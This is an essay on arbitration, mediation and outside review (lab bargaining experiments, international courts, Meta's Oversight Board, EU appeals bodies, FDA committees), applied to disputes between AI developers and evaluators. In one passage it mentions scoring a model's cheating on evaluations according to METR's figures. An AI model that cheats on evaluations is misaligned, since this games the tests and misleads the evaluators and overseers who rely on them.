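Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, pointed out that participants in that experiment had seen the arbitrator's past awards in a different form under each procedure, which might have affected their behaviour. In his own experiment, he gave everyone the same table of 100 past awards. His 48 pairs of students each bargained for 20 two-minute rounds over $2, with five rounds under each of four procedures, and exchanged only numbers through a computer.

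Disputes were more frequent under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. This is surprising because final-offer arbitration was the bigger gamble, so a cautious person should work harder to avoid it. A typical conventional award would leave a participant about 30 cents above or below an even dollar, while theory predicts final offers that would give the winner about $1.38 and the loser about 63 cents. The difference in dispute rates was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages (p = 0.13), but it was significant in a regression that accounted for differences between pairs.

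Dickinson's remaining procedure was "combined" arbitration, which uses final-offer rules when the arbitrator's preferred award falls between the two offers and conventional rules otherwise. In theory, the two sides' offers should converge, leaving nothing to arbitrate, but in the laboratory this procedure had the highest dispute rate of those tested. People drafting contracts for AI disputes probably shouldn't choose a procedure based on theory alone.

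Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, raised a more basic objection to all the experiments with computerised arbitrators. Extreme demands can't influence the awards of a computer that draws them at random, so those experiments couldn't test chilling in its original sense. They also gave bargainers a reason to hold out, since anyone willing to take the gamble would get a fair share on average.

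In Kritikos's own experiment, which used human arbitrators, pairs made alternating offers over a sum worth about €13, which began to shrink after the second offer. About 10% of negotiations failed when there was no arbitrator. A third failed under conventional arbitration, but only slightly more than 10% did under final-offer arbitration. Final-offer arbitration also raised the share of even splits from under half of the outcomes to 80%. Bargainers seem to have aimed for whatever they thought the arbitrator would like. That is acceptable when dividing €13, but less acceptable if the party with the stronger evidence agrees to a midpoint because it looks reasonable.

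Dorobiala and colleagues added a condition in which one side knows more than the other, as is nearly always true in AI disputes. In their experiment, one player knew whether their case was strong, worth $3.75 on average at arbitration, or weak, worth $1.75. The other player had to make an offer knowing only that two cases in three were weak. Arbitration cost each player 75 cents.

Any player would accept an offer of $3.00, but only one with a weak case would accept $1.00. The low offer still costs less on average, about $2.17, because two times in three it is accepted, and otherwise the dispute goes to arbitration and costs $4.50. In theory, a third of conventional cases should therefore end in arbitration, even though both players would save money by settling. An outside evaluator that can't tell how good a developer's internal evidence is faces a similar choice about how much to demand.

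They also varied when the two sides had to submit their final offers. Disputes were 15 percentage points more frequent than under conventional arbitration when the offers came after settlement talks, and about as frequent when they came before. Earlier experiments had mostly put the offers after the talks, although under the American Arbitration Association's default rules the parties exchange them two weeks before the hearing.

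| Experiment | Arbitrator | Disputes under final-offer arbitration, compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Computer | 10 points higher |
| Dickinson | Computer | Higher |
| Kritikos | Human | Lower |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, offers after talks | Computer | 15 points higher |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, offers before talks | Computer | 4 points lower |

Final-offer arbitration doesn't reliably resolve deadlock. A developer and an evaluator who wanted to use it anyway, say to set the number of days of access, should exchange final offers early and keep talking. Exchanging offers early may also encourage them to share information. Dorobiala and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to volunteer private information once the potentially binding offers were in.

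The finding that any arbitration increases disputes may apply better to disputes over access than to disputes over release. In most of these experiments, players who had no arbitrator and failed to agree both got nothing. A dispute over access is similar, because without an agreement the evaluator gets no model to test and the developer gets no outside review. In a dispute over release, a developer that fails to persuade its critics can usually release the model anyway.

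### Each side's idea of a fair result

When two people who have seen the same 100 awards both prefer to leave the decision to the arbitrator, Dickinson's explanation is that they are optimistic, each expecting the ruling to favor their side. The best-known evidence for this optimism comes from experiments that the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran with several co-authors and reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997).

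Participants in one experiment read the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. Although both had read the same file and an accurate guess earned a bonus, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the drivers', and the settlements they considered fair averaged about $17,700 more.

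In another version, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. People who knew their side seem to have read the evidence selectively and sincerely believed the conclusions they drew.

Warning participants about the bias didn't help, because they assumed it applied to their opponent. Making them list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating cut the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

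Both remedies could carry over to AI evaluations. Although a developer always knows its own role, it doesn't know before testing starts which scoring rule will favour its model. Two organisations would have found it much easier to agree on how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating before they saw METR's three figures. A contract could also require each side to send the neutral third party a list of the weakest points in its own argument, which would take almost no effort.

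Experienced negotiators with real stakes show the same bias. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a survey of school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania, where both sides argue about pay by pointing to "comparable" districts. The districts that unions listed as comparable paid about $700 a year more on average than those that boards listed. AI companies and evaluators make a similar choice when they decide which older model or human baseline to measure a new model against.

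Optimism probably doesn't fully explain deadlock. According to Dickinson, Farber and Bazerman (1989) concluded that differing expectations alone can't account for dispute rates in the field under conventional and final-offer arbitration.

### What litigants want and what they get

For *Inside the Mind of the Client*, Donna Shestowsky, a law professor and psychologist, surveyed 335 civil litigants in California, Oregon and Utah, rather than students given hypothetical disputes. She surveyed them soon after their cases were filed and again three weeks after the cases closed. All of them had mediation and arbitration available.

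In the part of this research on preferences, litigants liked mediation, trial before a judge, and negotiation between lawyers with the clients present. They liked arbitration least, whether binding or non-binding. This is almost the reverse of the 1976 ranking. But it doesn't show that people with real stakes refuse to hand over the decision, because these litigants preferred a judge's binding verdict to an arbitrator's non-binding opinion. Perhaps they trusted judges more, or knew what a trial was. Shestowsky also found that many litigants didn't know which procedures were open to them.

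The main influences on litigants' choice of procedure were their lawyers' advice and the wish to keep costs down. *Disputants' Perceptions of Dispute Resolution Procedures*, a separate study that followed litigants over time, found that their initial preferences didn't predict which procedure they used, possibly because their lawyers decided.

When a third party decided the case, litigants who had wanted this were content, and those who had wanted to keep control were unhappy. But people who wanted control and then settled were not necessarily any happier, probably because their lawyers had negotiated without them.

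### From students to AI companies

Shestowsky's results are the strongest reason not to predict a company's behaviour from an individual's preferences. A developer's safety researchers might welcome a binding ruling on a test result, while its lawyers worry about liability and its investors about the release date. The lawyers' views are probably a better guide than the researchers' to whether the developer will sign an arbitration clause.

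The typical participant is also very different from an AI executive. The early studies of procedural preference relied on American university students, mostly of European descent (Lind, Huo and Tyler, 1994). Replications in Western Europe found only minor differences, but that is little evidence about people who negotiate for a living. Dickinson's students each earned about $19 for 75 minutes of work. A delay to a flagship model could cost its developer many millions, and such high stakes might make the developer more careful, more attached to control, or both.

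A review of bargaining experiments found that dispute rates in the laboratory were quite similar to those in field studies, which gives some reason to trust the bargaining results outside the laboratory. But this finding is about how often people fail to settle, not which procedure they would choose.

Repeated dealings could make parties more or less likely to use arbitration. In one experiment on repeated bargaining, people who used either conventional or final-offer arbitration once became more likely to use it again. A developer and an evaluator who meet over every new model could fall into the same habit. But a good reputation can make a ruling unnecessary. Kritikos describes an experiment by Gary Charness (2000) that first sorted players by how much of $5 they gave to a stranger. Generous players who knew they were facing another generous player lost less to disputes than those who didn't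 know. When generous and selfish players met and knew it, they lost more. Information about a partner's past behaviour therefore helped only when both players had been generous.

Finally, in nearly all of the bargaining experiments, a settlement counts as a success and a dispute as a waste of money. This makes sense when the outcome affects only the two parties. But if a developer and an evaluator settle by cutting a worrying paragraph from a report, they avoid a dispute and harm everyone who would have wanted to read that paragraph. A procedure that sends more disagreements to a neutral third party could therefore be better for the public even if it is worse for both parties.

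## Disputes between states: when governments accept binding rulings

Governments are experienced negotiators with far more at stake than most of the people in the previous section, and they are hard to force into court. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have consented, either for that dispute or in advance through a treaty. It has no police to enforce its judgments. An AI developer is in a similar position where an outside evaluator's verdict has no legal force. Political scientists have coded many of the choices governments make about accepting binding rulings, so it is possible to study which disputes governments hand over and what happens afterwards.

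Their studies cover arbitration and also adjudication, which means going to a standing court instead of a tribunal set up for one dispute.

### Effective but rarely chosen

*Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, by Gent and Shannon, examines why states rarely use arbitration and adjudication for contentious questions, such as who owns a territory or a stretch of sea. Earlier research had found both methods highly effective at producing agreements and ending conflicts.

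The same two scholars' 2010 study of territorial claims, which Gent summarises in *Publications*, found that binding procedures ended claims more effectively than other techniques. They give three reasons: a ruling has legal standing, a government that defies it damages its reputation, and a leader who obeys it can tell voters that the court left no choice.

Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements*, studied whether states carried out their agreements in territorial, maritime and river disputes. States were more likely to comply when an international institution had taken an active part in the settlement, especially when its decision was binding.

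To explain why states still avoid these procedures, Gent and Shannon analysed attempts to settle the same three types of claim. States choose a procedure for each attempt, and one claim can go through many attempts over several decades. Gent and Shannon found that states were less likely to use a binding procedure when they had a greater need to keep control of the decision. That need depends on salience, outside options and the history of negotiations.

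A government that could lose a populated province has more reason to keep control of the decision than one that could lose fishing rights around an empty rock. The Issue Correlates of War project, a database of such claims, scores their salience, or importance, from features like whether people live in the territory and whether it holds valuable resources. A comparable score for AI disputes might count how much revenue depends on a release and whether a competitor is about to launch.

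A state's outside options include force, economic pressure, and staying on land it already occupies. These options have the same effect as a low penalty for overriding advice in the worked model.

Two governments' history of negotiating a dispute is different from their record of cooperation. They can reliably keep trade agreements and still fail repeatedly to agree about one island. The failed talks give them a reason to try an outsider, while their good relations may only make them more patient with each other. For AI, this suggests looking at how often the same question has caused deadlock. A developer and an evaluator who had argued about how to score cheating for three models in a row would have a better reason to appoint an arbitrator than two organisations that had only worked together for a long time.

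The result is a correlation, because nobody assigns border disputes to procedures at random. But it fits what the theory predicts and comes from real decisions with serious consequences.

In a 2013 essay on the same question, Gent added uncertainty, armed conflict and the bias of the third party to the list of influences. Gent advised people who want more binding settlement to encourage the choice of unbiased judges and to reduce the stakes and uncertainty of a ruling. In an AI dispute, the simplest way to reduce both would be to ask a smaller question, such as whether a test score crossed a threshold.

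### Rulings that the stronger side will obey

In their 2014 study on the balance of power, Gent and Shannon treat arbitration as part of bargaining between states that could go to war. A hypothetical numerical example shows why a ruling has to reflect that balance.

Suppose two states claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger state expects to win a war with probability 0.7, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 60 to the stronger state (70 minus 10) and 20 to the weaker one (30 minus 10). Both prefer a ruling to a war only if the ruling gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. The stronger state would do better by fighting than by accepting an even split, even though an outsider might consider that split fair.

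Uncertainty about the ruling adds another difficulty. If the arbitrator is equally likely to award the stronger state 50 or 90, the average is 70, and both sides might sign. But the stronger state would defy an award of 50, and the weaker state would defy an award of 90, which leaves it with 10, so the agreement to arbitrate would not bind them in practice. If defying a ruling also reduced a state's payoff by 15 through lost reputation, both states would comply with either award, because fighting would then be worth only 45 to the stronger state and 5 to the weaker.

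Gent and Shannon studied compliance with past rulings on territory. They found that states were less likely to comply when the ruling required the stronger side to make the greater concessions.

In the Beagle Channel dispute, Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands near the southern tip of South America and agreed to arbitration. In 1977 the tribunal awarded the islands to Chile. Argentina, which had the stronger military, declared the award void in January 1978 and came close to invading that December. The two governments then accepted mediation by the Pope, which led to a treaty in 1984. Chile kept the islands, and Argentina got control of most of the surrounding waters it cared about.

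The mediator succeeded partly because he could bring more issues into the negotiation. The tribunal had to decide where the border legally ran, so it could not give one side the land and the other the sea. An arbitrator who had to decide whether an AI model had crossed a risk threshold would face the same limit, but a mediator could propose releasing the model to a few hundred vetted customers while testing continued.

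Stronger states do sometimes comply. In February 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert on its border with Libya. Libya had occupied it for about two decades and had the larger army, but its troops left within four months. The case is a weaker counterexample than it looks, though, because Chad had routed Libyan forces in 1987 with French support.

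This implies that an arbitration agreement for AI disputes may work only if its rulings roughly match what the developer could get without it. An evaluator would get a quicker and more orderly settlement, but not much better terms. Arbitrators could require more of the developer if it had more to lose by defying a ruling, for example because its customers insisted on compliance.

### Political cover for a concession

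A government can also want a binding ruling because it expects to lose. Allee and Huth (2006) argue in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* that leaders use courts as political cover. A president who would look weak for giving away an island in negotiations can claim to be respecting the law if a court orders it.

One study of rounds of talks over disputed territory in the twentieth century compared leaders who chose a legal procedure with those who kept negotiating. Leaders were more likely to choose a legal procedure when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition, and also when the dispute mattered a great deal to people at home.

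The second result seems to contradict Gent and Shannon, who found that salience makes states keep control of the decision, but the two findings may be about different kinds of salience. A territory can be valuable to a government because of its oil or its harbour, which is a reason not to risk losing it in a binding ruling. It can also matter so much to the public that any voluntary concession would be a scandal, which gives a leader who privately wants to settle a reason to let a third party order the concession.

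In *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, Beardsley and Lo (2014) use the Issue Correlates of War data to study how outsiders help states make unequal concessions, where one side gives up much more than the other. They argue that outsiders provide political cover and ease the "commitment problem", the fear that the other side will take a concession and later break its word. Mediation does both less well than a legal ruling, and is especially limited in easing the commitment problem.

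AI companies have something like both types of salience. They have a reason to keep the release decision because it affects their revenue, and a reason to give it up because they would be blamed for volunteering a delay. Evaluators may also need cover from criticism. A nonprofit that withdrew a serious warning after talks with a developer would look captured to other safety researchers, but it could withdraw the same warning after a ruling without much embarrassment. A ruling provides this cover only if the likely critics respect the arbitrator, so a panel that everyone thinks the developer controls would be useless.

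### Choosing the third party

In a 2010 study, Gent and Shannon found that the procedure for settling a dispute mattered much more than the third party's bias. The third party's characteristics had no effect on whether an attempt succeeded.

Bias still matters indirectly, because rival states generally turn to unbiased outsiders for binding procedures. A companion study by Gent and Shannon (2011) of river, maritime and territorial claims found that biased third parties were more likely to provide "good offices", such as a venue or a line of communication, and less likely to arbitrate. They also dealt with a narrower range of issues. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access or money could therefore be useful as an adviser but unacceptable as an arbitrator.

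A biased arbitrator might still do harm. States rarely appoint one, so there is little data on what would happen if they did. If a law imposed a particular arbitrator on AI developers, they could not screen out biased candidates as states do.

Parties also have to guess how competent a third party is. In a 2019 chapter on crisis mediation, Gent argues that disputants judge a mediator's expertise by reputation. In civil wars, states and organisations with mediation experience and recent successes were more likely to be chosen. Relying on reputation leads to better mediators, but it also gives mediators a motive to produce quick, visible results, even if these only calm the conflict temporarily.

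Something similar can happen between nonprofits and their donors. In a 2015 model by Gent, Crescenzi and co-authors, a nonprofit's reputation can become so important to its survival that it gets in the way of the nonprofit's long-term goals. Crisis mediation is one of their illustrations. An AI evaluator with a reputation for smooth cooperation might win more work from developers, which is one reason to be careful about treating prior cooperation as evidence of good judgement.

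### Do binding rulings work, or do states submit easy disputes?

The most serious doubt about the evidence is that states choose which disputes to submit, and they may submit the ones they are ready to settle anyway.

Suppose 50 disputes are easy and 50 are hard. Easy ones end 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, regardless of the procedure. States send ten to arbitration, nine of them easy. On average, 74% of the arbitrated disputes will end, compared with 47% of the rest. Arbitration looks very effective, although in this example it has no effect on whether disputes end.

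Selection can also make arbitration look harmful when it helps. If states turn to arbitration only after everything else has failed, nine of the ten arbitrated disputes might be hard. Even if arbitration doubled the chance of ending a hard dispute, from 20% to 40%, only 44% of the arbitrated disputes would end, compared with 53% of the others.

| Disputes sent to arbitration | True effect of arbitration | Arbitrated disputes that end | Other disputes that end |
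|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy, 1 hard | None | 74% | 47% |
| 9 hard, 1 easy | Doubles the chance for hard disputes | 44% | 53% |

Gent and Shannon's findings point mostly to the first pattern. If states keep control of the decision when an issue is salient, and accept rulings only when they expect the rulings to reflect the balance of power, the disputes that reach a tribunal are probably easier than average. Researchers can adjust for salience, which coders have measured, but not for a willingness to settle that only the two governments know about.

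Political cover complicates the objection. A government that is privately ready to concede but can't be seen conceding has selected an easy dispute, yet the ruling still makes a real difference by giving it cover. A ruling would have no such effect on a government determined not to concede. On this account, binding procedures work for some disputes, but their high success rate doesn't show what would happen if states had to use them for all disputes.

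In a thesis on international territorial conflicts, Prawer argues that most arbitrations and adjudications are attempts to manage a conflict rather than resolve it. He also concludes that the data do not support the existing explanations of how states choose a method, which directly challenges the literature that Gent and Shannon belong to. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. If the aim was to avoid a war, a ruling that stops the shooting but leaves both governments resentful is a decent result, though it fails if the aim was to resolve the conflict.

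The same ambiguity would affect AI disputes. A ruling might settle which safeguards a company must use for one release while the company and its critics still disagree about how dangerous the model is, and for most practical purposes that would be enough.

### Agreeing before the dispute exists

One way to reduce the selection problem is to look at states that accepted binding procedures before they knew what the dispute would be. Prawer recommends, as a policy, that parties agree on the method of dispute resolution beforehand.

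Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?*, found dispute resolution clauses in about half of a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The clauses were more common where cooperation was difficult because the future was uncertain, each side was tempted to cheat, or a government might later want to go back on its promise. Some treaties' dispute clauses do not provide for a binding ruling and only require the parties to consult each other.

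Contracts between developers and evaluators have all three difficulties. Nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, the developer is tempted to give less access than it promised, and a promise made a year before a release may seem burdensome a week before it. Koremenos's pattern suggests that these contracts would include dispute clauses. People drafting AI treaties must also decide whether to include such clauses.

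In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) explains why states might still refuse binding rulings. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but when a tribunal exposes a state for breaking an agreement, the state loses reputation that the other side doesn't gain. A clause requiring binding rulings makes violations less likely but increases the two states' combined loss when violations still occur, so they may rationally prefer a weaker agreement.

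The argument applies quite well to a nonprofit evaluator, which gains nothing when a ruling embarrasses a developer. Cash damages would solve the problem Guzman describes, but they would also give the evaluator a reason to find fault, since it would collect money whenever a developer lost. The contract could send the money to somebody else, but then the evaluator and developer would again be jointly worse off.

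Advance consent has a mixed record when a powerful state objects to the case. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting armed rebels, relying on the United States' 1946 general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew from the proceedings, ended its general acceptance and ignored the 1986 judgment. China accepted compulsory arbitration of some disputes when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. When the Philippines began arbitration over the South China Sea, China refused to take part and rejected the tribunal's 2016 award.

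These two famous failures aren't a representative sample, and many less dramatic cases go better. But they fit the selection objection. When states can't choose which disputes go to a tribunal, some of the hard ones reach it, and compliance gets worse.

### Where companies differ from states

The comparison between states and AI developers is weakest on enforcement. National courts can enforce an arbitration award against a company, seize its assets or order it to stop doing something, but no court can do this to a great power. Gent and Shannon's findings on compliance therefore probably overstate how often a developer would defy a ruling. Their findings on willingness to accept binding rulings may apply more strongly, since a developer that signs an arbitration clause gives up more than a state, which can always refuse to comply.

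Land is also easy to divide. A tribunal can draw a border anywhere between the two claims, and it can award grazing or fishing rights across the line. Disputes about days of access can be divided in a similar way. A release is harder to split, although a company can restrict the customers or the features. A finding about what a model can do shouldn't be split at all, because the midpoint between two estimates may have no support in either side's evidence.

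Disputes over AI models also need to be resolved much faster than disputes over borders. Norway and Russia settled their dispute over the Barents Sea in 2010, after nearly four decades of stalemate, according to ICAS's *Managing Maritime Disputes Today*. The settlement was still useful after that long because the sea was still there to divide. The Beagle Channel arbitration took about six years, and an AI model would be obsolete long before a tribunal that slow reached a decision.

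While a dispute is pending, a release can do damage that a later ruling can't undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files the public has downloaded, and in either case it can't reverse an attack already carried out with the model's help. An arbitration clause therefore has to say whether the developer may release the model during the proceedings. If it may, the developer can win by handing over evidence slowly. If it may not, an evaluator can delay a release that a competitor wants held up simply by filing a complaint.

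The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures, which temporarily preserve each side's rights until the judgment. An AI equivalent might freeze a release for ten days and then let it go ahead unless the arbitrator has found a serious problem. The length of the freeze, and who wins if the arbitrator runs out of time, could matter more to both sides than who the arbitrator is.

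## Other industries: companies and regulators that let outsiders decide or advise

Few companies let outsiders overrule them unless the law requires it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is an exception. Its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on some questions and gives only advice on others. This is probably the closest existing parallel to an AI developer accepting the same arrangement.

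### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after years of criticism over posts it had removed or left up. The board has 21 members from around the world. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can take a dispute over a post to the board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board chooses which cases to hear. Its ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out could break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta can reject these recommendations, but it must respond publicly to each one within 60 days.

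In September 2026 the board used both powers. Someone had posted an AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor appearing to make an inflammatory remark about refugees. Meta left it up because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it and it didn't seem to interfere with an election. The board ruled that the video broke Meta's rules on hateful conduct, and Meta said it would take it down, as Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) adds that the board recommended nine policy changes, such as making high-risk AI content less prominent in users' feeds. Meta has until mid-November to respond to the recommendations and can reject all of them.

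Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to keep the board running through 2028 (Rooprai, 2026, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, Reuters). But Meta still chooses whether to renew the funding. An AI evaluator funded through a similar trust would be more independent than one that negotiates a fee for each model, at least until the money began to run out.

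The Oversight Board published more than 200 decisions in its first five years, according to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The board's own review of those years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta has kept its promise to obey the binding ones. The board has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check it by looking at whether a post is still up.

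It is harder to tell how often Meta follows the board's advice, because that depends on what counts as following it. In the same review, the board said Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* had given a figure of 74% of 317, but that included work in progress and things Meta said it already did, so the 75% may include them too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a figure of 80% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, including those it was only "exploring".

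Meta can take more than a year to decide on a recommendation. In June 2025 it responded to the Oversight Board's recommendation to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy by saying that it was assessing feasibility. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table of its responses, still listed that answer in August 2026.

Meta sometimes marks a recommendation complete without meeting the board's criteria for completion. After Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track what was spreading on its platforms, the board recommended giving CrowdTangle's former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. The board would count this as done once Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete because it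 had improved the application process. A developer that agreed to "implement" an AI evaluator's advice could likewise use its own definition of the word, unless the two had agreed who would check.

Meta also refuses some of the board's recommendations. In December 2022 the board published a review of "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by high-profile users extra review before Meta removed them. According to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*, in 2023 Meta accepted 26 of the review's 32 recommendations at least in part, but refused to disclose publicly who was in the programme. In May 2026 Meta declined to create separate rules for AI-generated content, which would have covered labels, a file's history and users' duty to disclose their use of AI. Four months later, the board called Meta's safeguards in this area "consistently and fundamentally inadequate",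 but it couldn't order Meta to write the rules.

This division of powers fits Gent and Shannon's finding that states keep control of the decisions that matter most to them. A single post matters very little to Meta, but a policy affects billions of users and the company's relations with governments. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board criticised the changes in April, after Meta had made them, and issued 17 recommendations.

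The Oversight Board's binding rulings also cover very few of Meta's mistakes. Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people post each quarter. If people post 200 billion items, even a rate of 0.01% would mean 20 million mistakes a quarter, while the board has published about 200 decisions in five years. The board's advice could fix far more of these mistakes than its rulings can.

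Salience may be only part of the explanation. An order to take down a video is clear, and Meta can carry it out in minutes, whereas a policy recommendation may be expensive, vague or technically difficult. A sensible company might bind itself only to the orders even if it cared equally about both.

An important exception is Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's account in January 2021. Few moderation decisions have mattered more to the company, yet it chose to refer the case to its Oversight Board. The board upheld the suspension that May but objected to its having no end date, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Either outcome would have enraged a large part of the American public, so Facebook had a strong reason to let someone else take the blame. Governments get the same political cover from courts. An AI company might want it when some critics think a model is too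 dangerous to release and others think the company is exaggerating the danger.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for information about Meta's systems and admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It hoped that other platforms would set up similar bodies or use the board themselves. None has, which suggests that most companies don't want to promise voluntarily to obey outsiders, even if the promise covers only individual posts.

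### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union requires social media platforms to take part in outside review of their moderation decisions, but the results aren't binding. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can challenge a decision before an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. Users pay little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees, but a body whose income depended on users winning would have a reason to favour them.

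Nine of these bodies now belong to a common network, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*. One of them, User Rights, analysed 8,749 proceedings in its first report, according to its *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*. Another, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. It received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, about 3,300 of them within its scope. It ruled on about 1,500 of those and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of those rulings, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*.

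eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a lower rate for the bodies taken together. They reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved. Over the same period, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals systems, which reversed about 30%. For every case that reached an outside body, platforms handled roughly 90,000 internally.

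None of these percentages measures how often platforms are wrong. People who appeal twice probably have better cases than average, the same selection problem that affects the research on states. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out that the bodies also differ in when they started, which platforms they cover and what they accept. A higher overturn rate may therefore reflect a different mix of disputes rather than a stricter body.

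The evidence on cooperation is more useful for AI. YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe none of the disputed content, so the centre could decide only 29 of the 343 eligible YouTube disputes (about 8%), according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards it needed before sharing users' data, according to the Black Belt News Network. An AI developer could give a similar reason for withholding a model's raw reasoning or the details of a dangerous capability. Even if the developer were sincere, the reviewer would not have the material it needed to decide the dispute. Agreeing on security arrangements before a dispute begins would at least make it easier to tell a real objection from an excuse.

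Overturn rates also count only what the bodies decided, and a platform that loses can leave its original decision in place. A written question in the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), asked the European Commission in January 2026 whether it would set minimum standards for the system, including for how platforms implement decisions. Without a public record of implementation, a 52% overturn rate doesn't show how much the system helps users.

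### The FDA's advisory committees

By law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. The FDA takes advice from committees of outside experts but does not have to follow it.

The committees consist mostly of doctors, statisticians and other scientists. They usually include a consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. A 2007 law capped the number of members with conflicts of interest, and that number stayed low even after Congress lifted the cap in 2012, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*.

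At a typical meeting, the company and FDA staff present their evidence, members of the public speak, and the committee discusses the FDA's questions. The members then vote simultaneously, so that nobody follows a respected colleague, and explain their votes one by one. The FDA says it pays more attention to the explanations than to the totals. That makes sense when the vote is 7–6, and would also make sense if members of an AI safety panel rejected a risk report for completely different reasons.

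Daval and colleagues compared advisory committee votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021 with the FDA's later actions. They found that the FDA followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88% (RAPS, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*).

| Question and vote | Votes | Times the FDA followed the vote |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, in favour | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| New drug, against | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| New use of an approved drug, in favour | 36 | 33 (92%) |
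| New use of an approved drug, against | 21 | 18 (86%) |

In this study, the FDA was most likely to depart from its advisers by approving a new drug that they had voted against. The earlier *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covered 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015, found the opposite. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. The two studies covered different years and kinds of decision, and they may also have treated delays differently. If the FDA rejects a drug after a favourable vote and approves it two years later, the case can count as a disagreement or an agreement, depending on when the researchers stop tracking decisions.

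In 2025 the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven votes, with two approvals and one rejection, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

The best-known disagreement was over Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* recounts that ten of the eleven committee members said the data did not show it worked. The FDA approved it anyway in 2021, through a faster route that relied on the drug's effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, rather than on proof that patients declined more slowly. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* notes that three committee members resigned and that critics asked why the FDA had explained so little about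 its use of amyloid.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. It isn't clear how much the committee's vote contributed to these decisions. But the vote had put the objections on the public record before the approval, so insurers and doctors could use them. This is a reason for AI evaluators to insist on publishing their opinions, even if the developer is free to reject them.

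The 88% agreement rate needs careful interpretation because the FDA usually decides for itself whether to consult a committee. According to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, the division reviewing the drug normally makes that choice. It tends to call a committee when the evidence is difficult, which makes such frequent agreement more impressive. But the FDA is also consulting committees less often, with drug committee meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An adviser can lose most of its influence this way even if no one ever rejects its advice, so any report of how often an AI developer follows outside reviews should also give the number of releases that had no review.

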